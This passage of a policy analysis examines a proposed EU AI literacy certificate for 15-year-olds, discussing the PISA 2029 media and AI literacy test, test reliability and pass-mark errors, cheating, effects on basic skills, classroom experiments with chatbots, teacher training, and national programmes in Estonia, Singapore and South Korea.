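Some tasks will be short questions, many of them multiple choice. Others will be longer and take place on a simulated computer with a chat program and browser. In the draft's main example, the pupil plays a journalist whose manager sends a link to a trending news story. The pupil opens the story, types search terms into the browser and reads some of the results. These will probably be part of a closed simulation, so that every pupil finds the same pages. The pupil then reports whether the story is accurate, partially accurate or inaccurate, and links to sources that support this verdict. Afterwards the pupil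 might use a simulated AI tool to make a picture for a social media post.

This is a good task because it resembles something people should do in practice. A multiple-choice question can only test whether pupils know they should check a second source, and nearly everyone does. The simulated computer can record whether a pupil opens a second source without being reminded. The example isn't perfect in this respect, because the manager's message includes a list of steps.

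A task that asks pupils to decide which images are AI-generated may become outdated, as tips for spotting fakes do. The test designers could keep it useful by letting pupils look up where each image came from, as they do with the news story.

MAIL is related to the framework but is not a test of it. According to the framework's website, the project contributes to MAIL, and Catherine Adams of the University of Alberta was in both expert groups. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues used the framework to decide what MAIL should cover about AI. They describe the framework as more technical and MAIL as broader on media. A task for Shape 3 about training data for a recycling sorter would not fit MAIL well, and much of MAIL has little to do with AI. But MAIL would cover some topics that the framework's competences leave out, including deepfakes and the time pupils spend with AI systems. On those points,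 MAIL is closer than the framework to Mînzatu's "spot manipulation" and "know when to switch off".

### Countries and timetable

ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run PISA 2029, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. Fewer will probably take MAIL, because it is optional. In 2022, 64 of the 81 participants took the optional test on creative thinking, and in 2018 only 27 took the one on global competence.

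The OECD plans a pilot study and a field trial before the main test, and the draft's descriptions of low, intermediate and high performance will change in response to them. PISA field trials normally take place a year before the main test, so this one would be in 2028. The main test's results may not arrive until 2030 or 2031. The OECD says the first volume of PISA 2025 results is out and the others will follow in 2027.

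MAIL will therefore come too late to help the Commission design the certificate, though critics who call MAIL rushed are unlikely to want it sooner. It will also provide little information about the first certificate holders. PISA tests pupils aged from about 15 years and three months to 16 years and two months, so most of those who are 15 in the school year 2027/28 will be too old for it by spring 2029. The Commission could learn more from MAIL if it ran the pilot for a second year in the same countries and asked the OECD to compare schools that offered the certificate with similar schools that did not.

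### What happened with computer skills

The nearest precedent is the International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS), which has tested eighth-graders, most of them about 14, every five years since 2013. It also uses a simulated computer, on which pupils search for information, judge how trustworthy it is and make something like a poster or web page for a particular audience.

In the 2023 round of ICILS, 43% of pupils in the participating EU countries did not reach the basic level. The EU wants to bring that share below 15% by 2030. Almost all of these teenagers had grown up with phones and computers, so this result strongly supports the framework's claim that using a technology is different from being literate in it.

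ICILS also gives governments reason to doubt that a new test will improve teaching on its own. In Germany, the share of eighth-graders below the basic level rose from about a third in 2018 to about two-fifths in 2023, although politicians and newspapers had discussed the earlier results at length. School closures during the pandemic may be partly to blame.

*L'Union européenne prépare un certificat sur l'IA pour les élèves* (Loupia, 2026) and Euronews both report that the certificate will go to pupils who pass. If AI literacy is about as common as basic computer skills, two pupils in five could fail a test that measured it accurately. The Commission would then be under pressure to make the test easier.

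### Why a pupil is harder to judge than a country

PISA estimates averages for whole countries and does not grade individual pupils. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, and the OECD combines all the answers, so one pupil who slept badly or guessed well hardly affects a country's average.

On a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, about two-thirds of pupils score within 100 points of the average. If the test's reliability is 0.8, a typical pupil's score is off by about 45 points. Averaging the scores of 5,000 pupils reduces this error to less than one point. But a certificate depends on a single pupil's score, so the error isn't averaged out, and a bad night before the test can decide whether the pupil gets it.

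A test's reliability is the share of the variance in scores (the square of the standard deviation) that reflects real differences between pupils. If the reliability is 0.8, 80% of the variance reflects real differences and the other 20% is due to chance, such as which questions came up. A pupil's true score is the average she would get over many equivalent versions of the test if she didn't learn from them or get tired.

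If scores are normally distributed and the pass mark is at the average, the share of pupils who wrongly pass or fail is the angle whose cosine is the square root of the test's reliability, divided by 180 degrees. For a reliability of 0.8, the square root is 0.894, the angle is 26.6 degrees and the share is 14.8%. Out of 1,000 pupils, about 74 would pass although their true score was below the mark, and another 74 would fail although theirs was above it. With a reliability of 0.9, about 10% would wrongly pass or fail.

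| Reliability | Pupils on the wrong side of the pass mark | Pupils who would get a different result on a second version | Length, if a reliability of 0.8 takes 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 18% | 25% | 23 minutes |
| 0.8 | 15% | 20% | 40 minutes |
| 0.9 | 10% | 14% | 90 minutes |
| 0.95 | 7% | 10% | 190 minutes |

Existing AI literacy tests are mostly in the upper half of the table. Verí reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83 for a 51-question test for adults and 0.71 for its 12-question short form. Cronbach's alpha is a common estimate of reliability, based on how consistently people answer the different questions on one occasion. It doesn't count the effect of a bad night's sleep or a strict marker, so the true share of wrong results would probably be higher.

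Lowering the pass mark reduces the number of wrong results but increases the share of fails that are wrong. With a reliability of 0.8 and a pass mark one standard deviation below the average, about 9% of pupils would get the wrong result. About 16% would fail, and roughly a third of those would be good enough to pass. That matters if employers come to treat a missing certificate as a warning sign.

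Test designers have several ways to deal with this. They can make the test longer, although 90 minutes is a lot of school time for something that no timetable includes. An adaptive test, which picks each question based on how the pupil did on the previous ones, needs fewer questions per pupil, but designers would have to write many more in every language. They can also let pupils who narrowly fail try again. This helps many of those who deserved to pass, but also lets through more who didn't.

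They can also point out that ordinary school exams have the same problem, and societies accept it. That is fair, but a final school grade usually combines many pieces of work from several years, while the certificate may depend on a single morning's test. The Commission could avoid much of the difficulty by printing the score and its margin of error on the certificate instead of just a pass.

### Grading "responsible"

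The framework links the attitude "responsible" to most of its competences, so a certificate that ignored it would leave out a good deal. But a pupil's attitude is hard to measure with a test. Any 15-year-old who wants to pass will say she wouldn't forward an embarrassing deepfake of a classmate, though some of the pupils who say this will forward one when their friends are laughing about it in a group chat.

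One of MAIL's five areas is "Reflect and act ethically and responsibly". One planned task shows pupils photos and messages and asks which they would share. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues concede that answers to short questions about an abstract situation may differ from what pupils would actually do. They want to add evidence from the longer tasks, where pupils can choose what to do and which tools to use. For example, if a task involved writing a party invitation, the test could record whether pupils pasted a friend's address and phone number into a chatbot. Pupils would still know they were taking a test, but they would not know which of their actions counted.

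Some of the behaviour MAIL calls responsible also depends on political values. In the draft, pupils at the highest level of "Participate and collaborate" try to promote "transparency, inclusivity, and social justice" online. This may be acceptable in a survey, where no pupil loses anything by it, but with a certificate a pupil could get a worse result for having different political priorities, and parents would be entitled to complain.

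The certificate's test could cover only conduct that almost everyone agrees on, such as not sending other people's private data to a chatbot and saying when AI wrote part of the work. PISA already asks pupils about attitudes in questionnaires alongside its tests. The certificate pilot could do the same, as long as the answers were anonymous and didn't affect who passed.

### Pupils who use AI to pass

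Pupils have little reason to cheat in PISA, since they never receive a score, but they will have a reason to cheat for the certificate if it is worth anything. Even a simulated computer like MAIL's would not stop them from cheating at home, because an AI agent can search in a browser, compare sources and write the report to the manager.

Supervision in school would prevent most of this, but not coaching. Verí warns that questions about vocabulary are easy to coach for, and a pupil could memorise what "hallucination" means the night before the test without ever having noticed one. It is harder to prepare for an unfamiliar task by memorising answers.

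If the test lets pupils use AI, the French and Estonian trials show two ways of marking their use of it. Clerc and colleagues let pupils use a real chatbot and recorded whether they replaced a poor prompt or asked a follow-up question. Puppart and Aru showed every pupil the same saved ChatGPT answers. For a certificate, saved answers seem fairer, because a live chatbot might make an obvious mistake for one pupil and none for the next. They are also cheaper and work without an internet connection, but they can't show how well a pupil directs a conversation.

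Marking written answers from thousands of pupils would be expensive, but AI can help with that too. In the French trial, researchers checked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, against human markers on about a tenth of the material and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. It then scored the pupils' final answers. A certificate would need a similar check in every language, and a person to look at the scripts close to the pass mark. A person who samples the AI's marks and corrects the doubtful ones is doing more or less what Manage 4 teaches.

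### What the pilot would have to measure

The Commission should first find out whether the lessons make a difference. It could recruit 60 volunteer schools and draw lots, so that 30 teach the material in the autumn and 30 in the spring. Students at all 60 would take the test in January. Any clear difference between the two groups would then be due to the lessons, and no school would miss out. The students should take a second test a year later, because habits that soon fade are not worth certifying.

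The pilot should also give some pupils two versions of the test two weeks apart. If the pass mark is near the average and more than a fifth of these pupils pass one version and fail the other, the test's reliability is below 0.8, and the Commission should improve the test before issuing any certificates. This check needs only a few hundred pupils, so there is no good reason to leave it out.

Another risk is that the certificate would mostly measure reading. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues write that pupils can't be expected to think critically about media and AI if they are not fluent readers with a solid grounding in science and mathematics. The pilot could compare pupils' scores on the AI test with their scores on an ordinary reading test. If the reading test predicted those AI scores almost as well as a second version of the AI test did, the certificate would add very little to a pupil's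 school report. MAIL will allow a similar comparison on a larger scale, because reading is the main subject of PISA 2029.

The most convincing evidence would come from testing pupils without their knowledge. Some weeks after the certificate test, a history teacher could give the class an AI-written summary with two factual errors and ask them to use it for a short essay. Researchers would count how many pupils caught the errors and how many also rejected correct statements, and the teacher would explain the exercise afterwards. If pupils with the certificate did no better than classmates with similar marks in reading and history, the certificate would show only that they can pass a test about checking AI, which is not what Mînzatu promised.

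## Can schools teach it without weakening basic skills?

Schools can probably teach the certificate's likely content in about a dozen hours, too little time to do much harm to reading or maths. Pupils' use of AI threatens basic skills more than lessons about AI do. In controlled experiments, pupils who could use an ordinary chatbot while practising maths or studying a text learned less than pupils who worked without one. Teachers also need training, since in 2024 roughly half neither used AI nor felt able to teach with it.

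### One in three pupils below the basic level

The PISA 2025 results, which the OECD published in September 2026, are the best argument for putting basic skills first. The table shows the share of the EU's 15-year-olds who underachieve, meaning they do not reach the second of PISA's six levels.

| Subject | 2022 | 2025 | EU target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Almost 30% | 33.9% | Below 15% |
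| Reading | 26.2% | 31.3% | Below 15% |
| Science | 24.2% | 25.9% | Below 15% |

The 2025 figures come from a Commission analysis in The Brussels Times' *EU faces uphill struggle as one in three teens underachieves in school* (2026), and the earlier ones from Agence Europe's *Results of 2022 PISA study confront EU with twin challenge*. Schleicher (2026) writes in *PISA 2025*, the OECD's commentary on the results, that pupils at this level struggle to understand simple texts and may not grasp how a price relates to a number of units.

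Reading scores across the OECD fell by 25 points between 2018 and 2025. AI did not start the decline, since about 11 of those points were lost by the 2022 test, which most countries held some months before ChatGPT came out. Schleicher adds that most of the drop had already shown up in an earlier test of 9- and 10-year-olds. But pupils did much worse on tasks that require them to evaluate information and combine several pieces of evidence, and cases of fast, inaccurate reading nearly doubled to 9%. Engage 3, the competence of checking AI outputs, depends on these skills, because pupils have to compare two texts to check a chatbot's answer against a source.

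The Education and Skills Package includes a proposed Council recommendation that governments direct reforms and investment at basic skills, give schools and teachers more freedom, and rely on evidence-based methods. The most concrete measure is the European School Alliances, which are partnerships between schools in different countries. Each alliance needs a measurable plan to improve results in at least one basic skill, and the Commission hopes to support 100 alliances a year under the next EU budget, according to EUbusiness. If each had ten schools, 1,000 schools a year would take part, out of well over 100,000 in the EU. The alliances may show what works, but they are too few to raise the PISA averages by themselves.

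In ETUCE's *PISA 2025* (2026), published the day the results came out, the teachers' unions asked the Commission to put the teaching profession at the centre of the package. One of the two proposed recommendations is for governments to improve teachers' careers, working conditions and training. Governments and schools still decide how to divide teaching time between reading and AI literacy.

Pupils already use chatbots for schoolwork, and the weakest readers are the least able to catch a chatbot's mistakes, so schools have reason not to postpone AI literacy until reading recovers. The European Commission gives a weaker reason in its November text on human capital, where it estimates that around 60% of the workforce will require AI skills by 2027. That looks high, given that at most a third of workers used AI in the 2024 and 2025 surveys.

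In its advice on the PISA results, the OECD recommended teaching a smaller set of core topics properly instead of rushing through a long list. Three months earlier, it had co-published the AI literacy framework, which has 19 competences. A school can follow both only if it picks a few of the competences.

### Fitting it into existing subjects

Supporters reply that schools can teach AI literacy in lessons they already give. If each of the framework's 57 classroom tasks took one 45-minute lesson, they would take about 43 hours in total, compared with the roughly 900 hours of lessons European pupils have each year at that age. The five competences closest to Mînzatu's four aims for the certificate have 15 tasks, which would take about 11 hours.

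In the worst case, a school would take all 11 hours of AI literacy from the roughly 130 hours a year spent on lessons in the pupils' own language, cutting those lessons by about 8% for one year. The OECD treats 20 PISA points as roughly a year of learning, so if learning is proportional to hours, pupils would lose less than two points in reading. OECD reading scores have fallen by 14 points since 2022 without any AI literacy lessons.

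Some of the tasks would take even less time away from a subject, because pupils practise it while they learn about AI. Others need skills that many pupils lack.

| Task | Where it fits | What pupils need first |
|---|---|---|
| Compare an AI tool's maths solution with the teacher's method (Engage 3, basic) | Mathematics | A good grasp of the method |
| Check AI interpretations of a historical event against sources (Engage 3, advanced) | History | Fluent reading and knowledge of the period |
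| Recommend films to a character from a book (Engage 4, basic) | Literature | To have read the book |
| Check the dimensions an AI tool suggests for a garden (Create 3) | Mathematics | Ratios and proportions |
| Read model cards (Shape 1, basic) | Computing | Fluent reading of technical text |
| Look for persuasive features in screenshots of apps (Engage 1, advanced) | No obvious subject | Very little |
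| Sort everyday tasks into "AI Only", "Human Only" and so on (Manage 1) | No obvious subject | Very little |

The reply is convincing for Engage 3. A history class that checks an AI summary against two sources is doing ordinary source work, which is also the kind of reading pupils have become worse at. The check does take time, so the class will cover a little less of the period.

It is less convincing for Engage 1 and Manage 1. Weak readers can take part because these competences need little reading or subject knowledge, but no subject teacher has a reason to give up time for these competences. If every teacher is responsible for a topic, each can easily assume that a colleague has covered it. Such topics could go in a separate digital skills subject, which around three-quarters of European school systems already have in lower secondary school, according to the European Commission's *New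 reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026).

Weak readers can also be good at some of the more technical material. PISA 2025 tested computational problem solving, which includes breaking a complex problem into small steps. Almost two-thirds of pupils across the OECD reached the relevant level, but only half of all pupils both reached it and had basic proficiency in reading, mathematics and science, according to the OECD (2026). Nearly a quarter of the capable problem solvers therefore lacked at least one basic skill. A pupil who reads poorly might do well at the robot task for Manage 2 but fail the advanced task for Engage 3 because the sources are too hard for her to read.

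### Pupils who use AI score lower, but why?

In PISA 2025, an average of 46% of pupils across OECD countries said they use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, and only 14% said they never or almost never use them for any of the four schoolwork purposes in the questionnaire. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that pupils who never or almost never have AI draft their written assignments scored 509 points in science, while those who do so almost every day scored 481. By the OECD's rule of thumb, that 28-point gap equals well over a year of learning.

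A gap like this can arise even if AI has no effect. Suppose that, with or without AI, 100 strong pupils would score 550 and 100 weak ones would score 430. If 60 of the weak pupils and 40 of the strong ones use AI to draft essays, the users average 478 and the non-users 502. Non-users lead by 24 points only because weak pupils are more likely to want help.

Family background does not explain the gap. Pupils who don't use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer families, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. Pupils from poorer families usually score lower, so family background alone would put AI users ahead. More likely, struggling pupils turn to AI, AI weakens learning, or both. In Thailand and Macao, pupils who have AI draft their texts at least weekly scored more than 20 points higher in science than their classmates, while in Canada they scored 29 points lower. A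 chatbot seems unlikely to improve scores in Macao and damage them in Canada, so differences in who uses AI probably matter a lot.

Pupils' purpose in using AI matters too. Those who use it about once or twice a week "to help me learn" did about as well as non-users. That category includes pupils who ask for a second explanation of photosynthesis and pupils who ask for the answers to question 4, so the result offers little guidance on how to use AI well.

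In its press release on PISA, the OECD reported that frequent users who had learned at school to assess AI-generated information tended to do better than those who had not. But according to a footnote in the full results, the OECD found no link on average between science scores and having had tasks on assessing AI-generated information in class, after accounting for the background of pupils and schools. This considerably weakens what seemed to be direct support for AI literacy lessons. Tasks on judging online information in general did go with higher scores. Perhaps pupils learn to check sources best on all kinds of material, or perhaps good schools just set more of these tasks.

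PISA 2025 recorded how often pupils used AI and for what, but it could not observe whether they used it constructively, and the OECD warns against reading the results as cause and effect. The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* therefore goes further than the data allow when it says PISA 2025 has "confirmed" that the effect on learning depends on how constructively pupils use generative AI. The claim may well be correct, but the evidence for it comes from experiments. The same report also calls for large studies that follow European pupils over several years, which is the right way to find out about lasting effects.

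### Gerlich's survey of AI use and critical thinking

For the 2025 study that the framework cites, Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in Britain, the youngest of them 17, and interviewed 50. The correlation between AI use and critical thinking was −0.68, which is very strong for a survey. If you picked two respondents at random, the one who used AI more would score lower on critical thinking about 74% of the time.

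Gerlich's explanation is cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool, such as storing a number in a phone instead of memorizing it. People who used AI more also offloaded more, and those who offloaded more scored lower. This fits the idea that AI weakens thinking, but weaker thinking could equally lead people to offload more and use AI more. Age could also explain part of the pattern. The youngest respondents relied on AI most and scored lowest, but their scores may be lower just because they have had less education and experience.

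A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, however many people it covers. Researchers would have to measure the same people before and after they began to use AI, or randomly assign who gets it. The framework's warning about over-reliance would have been better supported by randomized experiments, whose results are also more worrying because they involved school pupils.

### What experiments with pupils found

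In the best-known experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 pupils in total, to practise maths in one of three ways (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). One group used only books and notes. Another also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. The third had a tutor version of the chatbot, which held teachers' notes on each problem and gave hints instead of answers. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

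| Group | Score in practice, compared with no AI | Score in the exam, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer. They did not think they had learned less, so they would have had no reason to change how they used it. The tutor version prevented the harm, but pupils who used it did much better in practice without any measurable gain in the exam. The OECD included the 17% figure in its 2026 review of digital education, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*. Chounta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Classrooms*, a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the same pattern using the OECD's term, the "AI learning paradox".

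Researchers at Cambridge University Press & Assessment and Microsoft tested how well 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 understood and remembered what they read. The pupils studied passages with a chatbot, by taking notes, or with both, and took a test three days later. Those who took notes understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot, as The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) also reports. Combining notes with the chatbot also worked better than the chatbot alone. Most pupils still preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more. Microsoft sells a chatbot, so it had no commercial interest in this result.

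Other experiments were more positive. In Nigeria, the World Bank offered secondary pupils six weeks of after-school English lessons in which they worked with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. Their English improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a large effect for six weeks. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some or all of the gain may have come from the additional teaching. Careers News' *Generative AI and Schools requirements* reports that when inexperienced tutors got suggestions from AI while they taught, their pupils still had to do the work themselves, and their pass rates rose by 9 percentage points.

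*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, identifies 52 papers on cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies of AI for pupils took place in American schools, where there had been none before. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that some uses look more promising than others but almost all the findings come with caveats. Most of these studies also tested older models. Today's chatbots solve school maths much more reliably, which makes them better tutors but also makes it even easier for pupils to skip the work.

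The experiments support the design of many of the framework's tasks. In several Create tasks, pupils do their own work first. If a teacher dropped this step to save ten minutes, the lesson would be close to what the worst-performing Turkish group did. The experiments also suggest a lesson for Manage 1. Pupils could practise one set of problems with a chatbot and another without, guess how well they had learned each, and then take a short test on both. Finding out that their guess was wrong would probably persuade them more than a warning from the teacher.

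None of these studies tested whether time spent on AI literacy lowers reading or maths scores. The certificate pilot could check this with little extra work if the schools gave pupils a short reading test before and after the lessons.

### What teachers can do now

In TALIS 2024, the OECD's international survey of teachers, about one in three lower secondary teachers across the OECD had used AI in their work in the previous year. Among those who had not, about three in four lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it, which works out to about half of all teachers. The survey is more than two years old, and many more teachers have surely tried AI since then.

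According to the European Commission, 29.7% of surveyed teachers in the EU had taken part in training on AI for teaching. That training may not cover what the framework requires. For example, a course on planning lessons with a chatbot does not prepare a history teacher to explain why the chatbot invents sources. The teacher may also pass on outdated claims, such as the framework's own claim that AI lacks originality.

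In a school with 40 teachers that matches these averages, 12 have had some training on AI and 28 have not. Giving each of the 28 two days of training would take 56 working days, during which someone else would have to teach their classes. Four in ten pupils across the OECD attend schools whose heads say that a lack of teachers already hinders teaching. In those schools, the training could damage basic skills more than the AI lessons do, unless governments pay for substitute teachers or schools hold the training outside term time.

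Teachers could recover some of this time by using AI. In a trial in England, secondary science teachers who used ChatGPT with a guide spent 31% less time planning lessons and finding materials. They saved about 25 minutes a week, or 16 hours over a school year, which is roughly the two days the training would take. But teachers would have to do the training first, and overworked ones might reasonably prefer to use the saved time to work shorter hours.

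### Estonia, Singapore and South Korea

Countries that have brought AI into schools have done quite different things.

| Country | What pupils get | Cost | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Access to chatbots, with guidance, for about 20,000 pupils in the first two years of upper secondary school since September 2025 | A few million euros a year, shared by the state and private donors | Training is part of the programme |
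| Singapore | Optional modules on AI in primary and secondary schools since 2025 | Five to ten hours of a pupil's time | About three in four already used AI in 2024 |
| South Korea | Textbooks with built-in AI from March 2025, which lost their official status after four months | Several hundred million euros of public money | Many found their training inadequate |

Estonia's programme, TI-Hüpe ("AI leap"), comes closest to a national test of teaching both with AI and about it. Its organisers argue that pupils will use chatbots anyway, so it is better that they do it with a teacher's help. The programme costs a few million euros for 20,000 pupils, or somewhere in the low hundreds of euros per pupil per year. At that rate, covering the EU's more than four million 15-year-olds would cost at least €400 million a year. Lessons using printed AI outputs would be far cheaper.

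Estonia's AI programme, TI-Hüpe, can't explain the country's good PISA results, because pupils took PISA 2025 before it started and most of them were too young for it. Schleicher also lists Estonia, with Japan, among the high-scoring countries whose pupils make limited use of AI for schoolwork. Because the programme started across the whole country at once, researchers will find it hard to separate its effects from those of other changes in the same years. Starting half of the schools a year later would have avoided this.

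Singapore's modules are a better model for the certificate, since they take about as long as the 15 tasks would. Singapore came first in reading in PISA 2022 and again in PISA 2025, though its score fell by eight points. These results do not show that the modules work, but students can evidently spend a few hours on AI and still read very well. Singapore had the advantage that its teachers were far more used to AI than Europe's.

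South Korea made the most expensive mistake by putting AI into core subjects before it had much evidence that the software improved learning, and by giving teachers little time to prepare. The EU's plan for a small pilot is much more cautious.

### Who would take a voluntary certificate

A voluntary certificate will probably widen the gap between schools at first. Heads of schools in better-off areas report being better prepared for digital teaching. Pupils from poorer families are also less likely to have had lessons on judging AI output, according to the OECD. The first schools to volunteer will mostly be those with spare teachers, keen parents and few pupils who struggle with reading.

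Suppose two schools have 100 pupils each. At the first, 90 pupils enter and 80% of them pass, so 72 get the certificate. At the second, 30 enter and 60% pass, so 18 get it, which is 54 fewer. If every pupil entered and each school's pass rate stayed the same, 80 and 60 would get it, a gap of only 20. Most of the difference therefore comes from how many pupils enter rather than from what they can do, but an employer comparing two applicants could not tell which of these explained why only one had a certificate.

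Governments could enter whole year groups automatically and let individual pupils opt out. This would conflict with treating the certificate as a free choice and take more school time, but it would reach the pupils least likely to learn about AI at home. The Commission could also reserve half of the pilot places for schools in poorer areas, which it needs anyway to find out whether the test works for weak readers. If those schools stay out, the pass rate will look good, but the Commission will learn very little about a third of Europe's pupils.

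Countries differ at least as much as schools. Across the education systems in PISA, the share of pupils who had been asked in class to judge AI-generated information ranged from 31% to more than 80%. A country near the top could offer the certificate with little extra work, but one near the bottom would first have to train teachers and find lesson time, and its government may decide that reading is more urgent.

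The certificate could still narrow some of these gaps. Few European countries have a national test of digital skills, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's classrooms face mixed results as generative AI reshapes learning* (2026), so a free test in every official language would save small countries the cost of writing their own. Pupils whose parents would never pay for a private course could get the same certificate as everyone else. To narrow the gaps, the Commission would have to provide lesson materials and teacher training along with the test, because the test alone would mainly show which pupils had learned about AI at home.
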